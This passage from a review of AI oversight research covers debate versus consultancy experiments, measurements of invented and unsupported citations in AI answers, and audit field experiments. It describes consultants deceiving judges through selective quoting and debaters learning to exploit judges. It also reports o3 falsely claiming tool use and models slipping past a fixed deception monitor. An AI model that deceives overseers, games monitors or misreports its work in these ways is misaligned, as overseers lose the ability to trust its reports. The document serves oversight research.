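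The judge grew suspicious and asked what evidence someone arguing for the other answer would use. The consultant quoted part of a report about the arrest of two Cuban agents and said there was no quoting space left for the rest of the sentence. Shortly after the verified extract ends, the story reports the Cubans' claim that they had been "framed by a fat little Russian". The consultant never mentioned this and described the Cubans as Pashkov's captured partners. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. The judge finished 60% confident in the wrong answer, while noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

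In the debate on the same question, the honest debater opened by quoting the line about framing. The judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer, but finished 99% confident in the right one after the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The researchers chose these transcripts to illustrate the contrast between debate and consultancy, so they are not typical, but the consultancy does show the most common cause of error in that set-up.

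An adviser can give a false impression of a text by quoting it selectively, even if every quote is genuine. Disclosure theory would predict this from an adviser who can withhold evidence but not forge it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply what the other side left out, but a judge with a single consultant has to guess that something is missing and ask for it.

After reviewing sessions that had gone wrong, the participants recommended asking the consultant to extend particular quotes or to quote randomly chosen parts of the story. Random requests are a slow way to find one decisive passage, because a consultant could quote only 500 characters per turn. That is less than 2% of an average story, so ten requests would reveal less than a fifth of it. Extending a suspicious quote is faster. In *The Cool War*, one more turn would have shown the text between the arrest and the claim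 of framing. A quoting tool that automatically showed the surrounding lines would also have revealed it.

Verified quotes are still much better than none. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only the advisers' arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. They were most accurate when they saw only quotes, because any free text made it easier to argue for the wrong answer. AI judges also sometimes believed quotes that had failed the check, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

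### AI models as advisers

Khan and colleagues made AI models more effective debaters than GPT-4 had been in 2023. Their main adviser was GPT-4-Turbo, a later model. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Help given to the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
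|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate made both human and AI judges 28 percentage points more accurate than they were without help. Even without help, people did better than guessing, so the wording of the answers must have contained clues. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap between judges who could read the story and those who couldn't.

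The causes of error were the same as in the earlier experiment. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotes badly in 67% of cases. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate didn't make them more accurate.

As the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. This result is relevant to RLHF because Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of it.

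Human judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of more than nine minutes each. Debate could be reasonable for auditing a sample of recommendations, but it would take too long for a nurse to use on every alert.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended beyond hidden stories. They used nine sets of questions, three of them about articles hidden from the judge. All the judges were AI models, and the adviser was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares judging a debate with answering directly, without the article or any adviser. Its last column covers five sets of text-only questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic.

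| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden from judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better with debate | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the advisers) | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

Debate helped fairly reliably when the judge could not read the text, and gave mixed results when the judge lacked only skill. It made no clear difference on a set of questions with images, where the judge also saw everything. The judge did better when it could read the hidden article than with any debate. Debate is therefore a partial substitute for seeing the evidence, and an institution that can show the evidence to a judge with time to read it should do so.

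Kenton and colleagues also tested a more realistic kind of consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On the hidden-article questions, the consultant chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges in this setup were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. This makes sense because a judge who accepted every recommendation from such a consultant would be right 88% of the time, while in a debate the judge hears reasons to doubt good advice as well as bad.

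Judges found a consultant almost equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, but in debate they caught many more of the adviser's wrong choices. Debate's large advantage in the main experiments therefore depends partly on the consultant being wrong half of the time. With a mostly reliable adviser, debate is worth using mainly where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

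### The dispute over hidden texts

Many researchers study debate because they expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who supervise them. Hiding a story from the judge may be a poor way to simulate that difference in ability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that earlier debate experiments mainly simulated it by giving debaters information the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues call the restriction on the judge artificial, because future systems are likely to differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read.

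Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the objection more specific in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*: debate seems to help less when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain with hidden passages may come from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge reason about it. A judge who receives the decisive sentence may need no special skill to use it.

In one experiment, AI judges saw both the problem and a stronger model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges endorsed wrong solutions about 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the model that had written the solution. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and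 when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

One defence of hiding the text is practical. Julian Michael notes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable tests of oversight are hard to design, which is why reading comprehension has become a common stand-in. Khan and colleagues first tried debates with nothing hidden. On nine of ten benchmarks, a GPT-4 judge was less accurate after a debate between copies of itself than with simpler methods. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debate, which a judge who already knows enough to answer can ignore. Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan's paper, later wrote that hidden information was "a pretty good setup for this now".

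Hidden evidence is also a common problem in its own right. A nurse without the sensor readings and a reader who never sees the retrieved pages both lack evidence that they could often understand. If debate works mainly by showing them the decisive part of that evidence, it gives them what they need. The experiments with hidden texts match these overseers' situation most closely, while results from experiments where the judge sees everything may not carry over to them.

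*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) supports treating missing evidence as a separate problem. It tested AI judges, which are models that check other models' answers, with and without the source material. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for the missing source. In one example, an answer about the cost of adding a second floor to a house contradicted the price range in the source, an error nobody could have found from the answer alone. Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the source was sometimes worse than no feedback, and the damage accumulated.

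### Human and AI judges

In the 2024 story experiment, human judges were more accurate than AI judges after debate (88% compared with 76%). Later comparisons, on subjects the judge may already know something about, have had less consistent results.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and that two AI models with no special instructions did about as well. AI judges told to adopt the viewpoint of a particular kind of person were right 78.5% of the time.

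Carro and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

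Among AI judges with no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance. People gained more from debate than the models did, but both models were still far more accurate afterwards because they started out knowing much more about the topics.

Limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold true beliefs and half to hold false ones, the judges started at about 50% accuracy. Debate then raised the accuracy of the Gemini 2.5 Pro judges by almost ten points but didn't help the Claude Sonnet 4 judges, and those with false beliefs became even less accurate.

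None of the advisers in this experiment had access to a text that the judges couldn't read, so the results don't settle who should judge hidden evidence. A model's general knowledge would be less useful for a question about one patient's readings. The story experiment is closer to that situation because its AI judges couldn't rely on such knowledge, but its models are now more than two years old.

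Several judges may be better than one in either case. Khan and colleagues found that combining up to six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate from 88% to 95–98%. In the 2026 experiment, the same kind of weighted vote was right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after it.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

A patient's record or a company's accounts can misstate the facts, whereas a story can't be wrong about its own plot. A false sentence quoted accurately from a record would pass the quote checker. Two advisers who had read only that record could argue honestly about it and still lead the judge to a false conclusion. One of them would need another source to find the error.

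Sensor data pose a different problem because they may contain nothing an adviser can usefully quote. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where advisers can give the judge verified evidence. A program could verify that ten heart-rate readings came from a particular patient, but ten readings would not show a danger that appears only as a pattern across several hours. An adviser choosing from a whole day's readings could probably find ten that look alarming and ten that look normal. Michael and colleagues raise a related concern that a debater may be unable to briefly justify knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's intuition.

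The experiments also guaranteed disagreement. The researchers gave the judge two answers, one of them right, and in the main debates they always had someone argue for the right one. Outside the laboratory, two copies of one model may read the same records and make the same mistake, and their agreement may then mislead a judge who treats their answers as independent evidence (correlation neglect). Kenton and colleagues leave to future work a debate in which both advisers can choose the same answer. The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree, but it helped only when it was better than the judge at evaluating solutions.

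None of the three main experiments with hidden texts trained the advisers on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues review more recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Advisers trained to win debates about hidden records might become better at finding the decisive passage, or better at ending quotes where the omission misleads the judge.

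## Measurements of citations in AI answers

A verified quote guarantees that its words appear in the hidden text. Citations in everyday AI answers usually guarantee less, to a degree that depends on how the system produces them.

### How systems make citations

In the simplest method, the model writes the citation itself as part of the answer. It generates a web address the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the address may look plausible but lead nowhere. If the software has numbered the retrieved documents, the model only has to write a number, and a program can reject any number that isn't on the list. In both versions, the model may still cite the wrong document.

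Software can attach citations to an AI answer from its record of what a search returned. In answers that use Google's search tool, each citation links a segment of the answer, marked by its start and end positions, to a web address. An address taken from search results almost certainly belonged to a real page when the search engine recorded it. But the citation doesn't mark where the relevant passage is in the source, so the reader has to find it.

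Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes citations that link to specific passages. A developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences. The model picks sentences to support each claim, and the software copies them from the document and gives their location, as character positions in plain text or page numbers in a PDF. Anthropic guarantees that these citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", so the model can't invent the quoted text.

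The guarantee covers the location of the passage but not whether the passage supports the claim. In the documentation's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the claim that the grass is green points to characters 0 to 20. A pointer to the sentence about the sky would have been just as valid. The feature also doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, and it can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

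A system can write the answer first and then search for pages that support it. These citations may be correct, but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls them unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer.

### Five checks on a citation

A citation can pass an easy check and fail a harder one. Most of the examples in the table come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated AI answers about the news. The Batman example comes from an experiment in Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026).

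| Check | Example of a failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | Three assistants gave convincing links to pages that did not exist | A program requests the page |
| The page is on the topic | An answer about the name "Gulf of America" listed an article on a mumps outbreak | A person or a model skims the page |
| The page supports the claim | An answer about China's exports gave many figures that neither of its sources contained | A person or a model looks for the claim in the page |
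| The model relied on the page | A model cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon for a fact about a Batman film, after researchers pasted four words into the summary | Someone changes the documents and runs the model again |
| The page is true and current | An answer about Tesla presented claims from a satirical column as fact | A person consults other sources |

A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

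A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to confirm a fact. If a model remembers from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the reader can still verify the answer. Faithfulness matters more to a doctor who uses an AI's answer as a second opinion and needs to know whether it came from the cited test result or from general knowledge the doctor already has.

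### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often cited addresses fail to open. They tested about 23,000 addresses that ten systems had given in answer to a set of research questions. When a page didn't open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted an address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Five of the ten systems show the range of results:

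| System | Links that did not open | Links counted as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed, so the agent may have taken them from an outdated search index. All of GPT-4o's dead links counted as invented, which suggests that the model sometimes wrote addresses itself.

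In Rao and colleagues' pooled results, deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search. A system's particular design therefore seems to matter more than whether it does deep research.

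The researchers describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive they rely on is incomplete. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented if it later disappears, which raises the measured rate. Other errors lower it, since an invented address can escape detection if the website redirects every unknown address to its home page.

A second test checked 168,021 web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited when answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses did not open. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, so a system's average can hide poor results in the field where errors do the most harm.

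Dead links are the easiest citation problem to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that applies the same tests, and let the three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% figure, but the improvement is large either way.

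The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that existed but was blocked. The method also needs a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the program but kept generating addresses that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

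### Pages that do not support the claim

A working link to a relevant page may still not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested this with 14 models acting as deep research agents. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for seven of the 11 frontier models:

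| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who only checks that a link works and the page looks relevant will therefore often be reassured about claims the page doesn't support. The other three models, which were open-source, produced a cited report in only 17% to 40% of attempts, and 24% to 51% of their claims had support.

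Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. However, the samples may be small. The test drew on 130 questions, but every published success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which would fit about 30 questions per model.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

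| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant at every setting. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which page a fact came from.

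The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 claims, 11 of them supported. The results also don't match those of the main test, where GPT-5.4 did better than it did here at every setting of 10 or more calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at every setting.

The scoring rules may account for part of the fall. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one. The judge also compares each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail against both. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such sentences.

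### How far to trust the automated judge

The results depend heavily on the judge model, which Onweller and colleagues don't name, so readers can't tell whether it came from the same company as some of the models it graded. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but don't report how often it was wrong. If it rejected one in five supported claims, even a model whose claims were all supported would score only 80%.

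The judge may also have missed evidence if it saw only part of each page. For the relevance check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. This is usually enough to tell what a page is about, but the sentence that supports a claim may come much later in a long report. The researchers mention the cut only for relevance. If they also used the shortened pages to check support, the 39% to 77% range may be too low.

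The judge gave a score of zero whether the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. A low score therefore doesn't mean the claims were false. Some may have been true but cited to the wrong page, which is a much less serious error in a medical answer than a false dose.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had annotators classify 50 sentences from AI reports by type of citation error, if any. Their automated method, which used GPT-5 mini, gave the same label as the annotators 76% of the time. People also found the task hard, and a third annotator had to settle disagreements between the first two. With this level of agreement, an automated judge can compare systems that differ greatly, but it can't reliably rank two models that are only a few points apart.

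### Where the errors enter

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can lose its citation or change meaning each time one agent passes it to another.

Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with only the material that agent had received. They distinguished four errors:

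- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence (hallucination).
- The input supports it, but only in a part that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

For each faulty sentence in a final report, the researchers traced back from the orchestrator to an agent that had made one of these errors. They applied this method to three leading open-source systems, using 20 research questions. The first column of figures gives the share of sentences needing citations that were adequately cited.

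| System | Adequately cited sentences | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The systems need different fixes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of an agent's internal notes instead of the web pages, which is mainly a record-keeping error. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often made up precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, which may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test the systems with the same model.

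The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards from each sentence and stops at the first error it finds, so it misses any earlier errors behind the same sentence. In separate samples of each AI-Q agent's work, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of sentences and the orchestrator in 31%, but many of the researcher agent's mistakes may never have reached a final report.

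Agents that condensed one document at a time had error rates of 1% to 15%, compared with 62% for an AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together. This fits the idea that models confuse sources when they combine many.

The team then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher agent's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of adequately cited sentences from 64.5% to nearly 70% without reducing the quality of the reports. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

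### Whether the model used the page it cites

Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a citation is faithful, because the text is the same whether the model got the fact from the cited page or already knew it. Wallat and colleagues looked for what they call post-rationalization, where a model decides on an answer first and then finds a source that seems to match. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents.

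The model first answered questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone gave no evidence for the claim, so a model that cited its real source should have ignored it. They ran the model again and counted how often it cited the altered passage:

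| Where the researchers added the phrase | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|
| A passage the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random passage | 12% |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" is the worst of three results for one model. It also excludes the roughly one-third of cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

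Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a comparison with unaltered passages. The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. When the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them. The added words therefore reduced the citation rate, which was high because of how the researchers had chosen the passages.

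Adding the words to passages that the model had retrieved but not cited caused it to switch its citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia material, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the original article was still available.

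Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. A citation that stays in place does not prove that the model used the source either, because the model might also have picked it by matching words. The test shows that some citations depend on superficial matches, but it does not measure what share of all citations are unfaithful.

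The same experiment tested whether rewarding correct answers also improves citations. It compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was right. None had significantly more faithful citations, and one was three points worse on one set of questions. The study could have detected a change of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely. This is unsurprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. But the researchers gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

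Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal mechanism that leads Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, to cite a document. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the strongest influences. In this model, citing seems to be partly separate from answering, which would explain how a few added words can move a citation without changing the answer. Nobody has shown that larger models work the same way.

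### Journalists' ratings of news answers

In the EBU study, which the BBC led, broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists checked and rated more than 3,000 answers. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

The journalists found at least one serious problem in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and serious inaccuracies in 20%. Sourcing problems included missing sources, unverifiable claims about sources, and cited pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of serious sourcing problems would have been about 18%.

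Long lists of links were sometimes misleading. Perplexity listed 19 links after one answer to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK but referred to only three in the text. Finland's Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, so the rates may not apply to ordinary questions. The raters also had a stake in the subject, since their employers want more control over how AI companies use their content. But their detailed examples are easy to check, and journalists can recognise an unsuitable source that an automated judge would accept.

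The share of the BBC's own answers with a serious problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first study, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in this one, even though the first study used paid versions of three of the assistants. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced the results and said the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures the following July, which suggests no newer round was available.

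The newest models in these measurements are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. These may cite more accurately, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a reason not to assume that they do.

### Why the figures disagree

Published error rates range from about 3% to more than 90%, largely because the studies count different things.

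| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | The link doesn't open and the archive has no copy | 3–13% of links |
| Onweller and colleagues | The page doesn't support the sentence | 23–61% of sentence–citation pairs (frontier models) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence that needs a citation has none that supports it | 41–93% of sentences |
| EBU | A journalist finds a serious sourcing problem | 31% of answers |
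| Wallat and colleagues | The citation follows added words | 12–57% of tested statements |
| Khan and Bhuyan (passages not cited before) | The citation follows added words | 3–15% of tested statements |

The reported error rate depends as much on whether evaluators count claims or answers as on how they define a bad citation. If 5% of claims have a bad citation and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. A developer counting claims and a broadcaster counting answers could therefore truthfully report 5% and 40% for the same system.

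Studies also differ in how they treat uncited claims. Hirsch and colleagues count a missing citation as a failure, whereas a study that examines only the citations present doesn't, so a system can improve its score there by citing only its safest claims. The questions also affect the results. AI-Q scored 58.7% on Hirsch's first 20 questions and 64.5% on the later 50, before the researchers had changed anything.

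### When a program opens the links

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Requiring citations can still be useful if a program opens the links instead, because citations tie each claim to a particular page that the program can check.

Some citation checks are nearly exact. A program can compare each cited address with the system's retrieval record and remove any that the system never fetched, as Hirsch and colleagues did before scoring reports. It can also confirm that quoted words appear in the source. These checks would catch most invented links and altered quotations with little effort.

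Checking whether a page supports a claim is less certain, but even an imperfect judge can help. If 60 of 100 cited claims are supported, and the judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, it accepts 54 supported claims and eight unsupported ones. This raises the supported share from 60% to 87%, but the judge also rejects six supported claims. A developer could have the system rewrite or remove the rejected claims, or send them to a person.

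A hospital could use a program to check a recommendation against private notes that the overseer isn't allowed to see. The program would tell the overseer only whether the cited entry exists and supports the recommendation. Someone with access to the notes would still have to check a sample of the program's results.

Developers could also use such checks in training. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding words to an uncited passage and penalising the model if its citation moves to that passage, but they haven't tried this. A model trained against a fixed check may learn to satisfy it without citing more honestly, just as some models learned wording that got past a fixed deception monitor.

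Checking a claim against its cited page doesn't establish whether the page is reliable. Perplexity's answer about Tesla cited a satirical column for the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions. A program that checked only whether the column supported the claim could have approved it.

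## Field experiments with random audits

A citation-checking program still needs sample checks, which are a kind of spot-audit. Governments have long used spot-audits to oversee people who report facts that only they know, such as a taxpayer's cash earnings or the amount of gravel in a village road. Researchers have tested this approach in large experiments that randomly varied the chance of an audit. Reviews of AI systems in use have mostly counted errors, so the evidence about people is a better guide to whether auditing changes what gets reported.

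### Danish tax returns

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. They randomly chose half for thorough audits and left the other half unaudited. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit, either with certainty or with a 50% chance.

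The audits showed that evasion depended heavily on who reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority, and evasion on income that such third parties reported was close to zero. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as self-employment earnings.

Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that no third party reported. Neither affected income that third parties did report, because people were already declaring almost all of it correctly. Third-party reporting had therefore improved compliance more than the threat of an audit did.

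The chance of detection explains why. If a tax office audits 2% of returns, it will catch at most 2% of the people who hide cash earnings. But a program can compare every return with employers' reports, so it will catch nearly everyone who understates a wage. The comparison between the two kinds of income was not randomised, and people who work for themselves may differ from employees in other ways. However, auditors miss some cash income, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

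An AI system's claims about its own work can be checked in the same way. When OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have used a browsing tool that was broken, the tool's log would have shown that the claim was false. Software outside the model's control could easily check every such claim against the log without showing the overseer any private data. As with stored audit evidence, neither the model nor its vendor should be able to edit the log. The log can show that a model opened a patient's file, but not that the model understood it, so questions of judgement still need audits.

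### Indonesian village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits where no reliable third-party record existed. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than the village government's usual annual budget. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent.

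Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would also read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one condition or the other, so that an audit in one village wouldn't worry officials in an unaudited village nearby.

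To measure theft, Olken needed an estimate of each road's true cost that did not depend on the officials or the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of material. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some sand and gravel always disappear during building, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses. Olken defined missing spending as the gap between the reported cost and this estimate.

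In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Estimates of the drop for the road alone range from about 5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the estimates were more consistent, at about nine points.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and the effect was not significantly different in villages that auditors had yet to visit.

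Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because an audit did not guarantee punishment. Auditors found a problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but usually a procedural one. Half of the villages had not kept their daily expense ledger properly, and 17% had too few receipts. Findings like these can embarrass an official but rarely prove theft. They were still informative, since villages that the auditors scored higher on administration also had less money missing.

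Officials also cheated where checking was hardest. The missing money came from overstated quantities of materials such as gravel, which can be checked only by digging up the road. Reported prices, which anyone can check with a supplier, were close to the true ones even in villages without the extra audits.

The audits may have shifted some misconduct into hiring. Auditors inspected the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In villages where an audit was certain, relatives of village officials became eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. In the whole sample, about 30% of households had such work. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to do a good job, partly because other well-connected villagers saw no similar increase, but he doesn't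 consider the question settled.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. He handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, which raised attendance by about 40%. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, and the overall effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a later paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that encouraging villagers to take part substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was certain. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect an auditor to do it. A nurse who knows that the hospital audits its alerts might likewise do fewer cross-checks, although this study can't show whether that happens.

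### Samples of AI output in use

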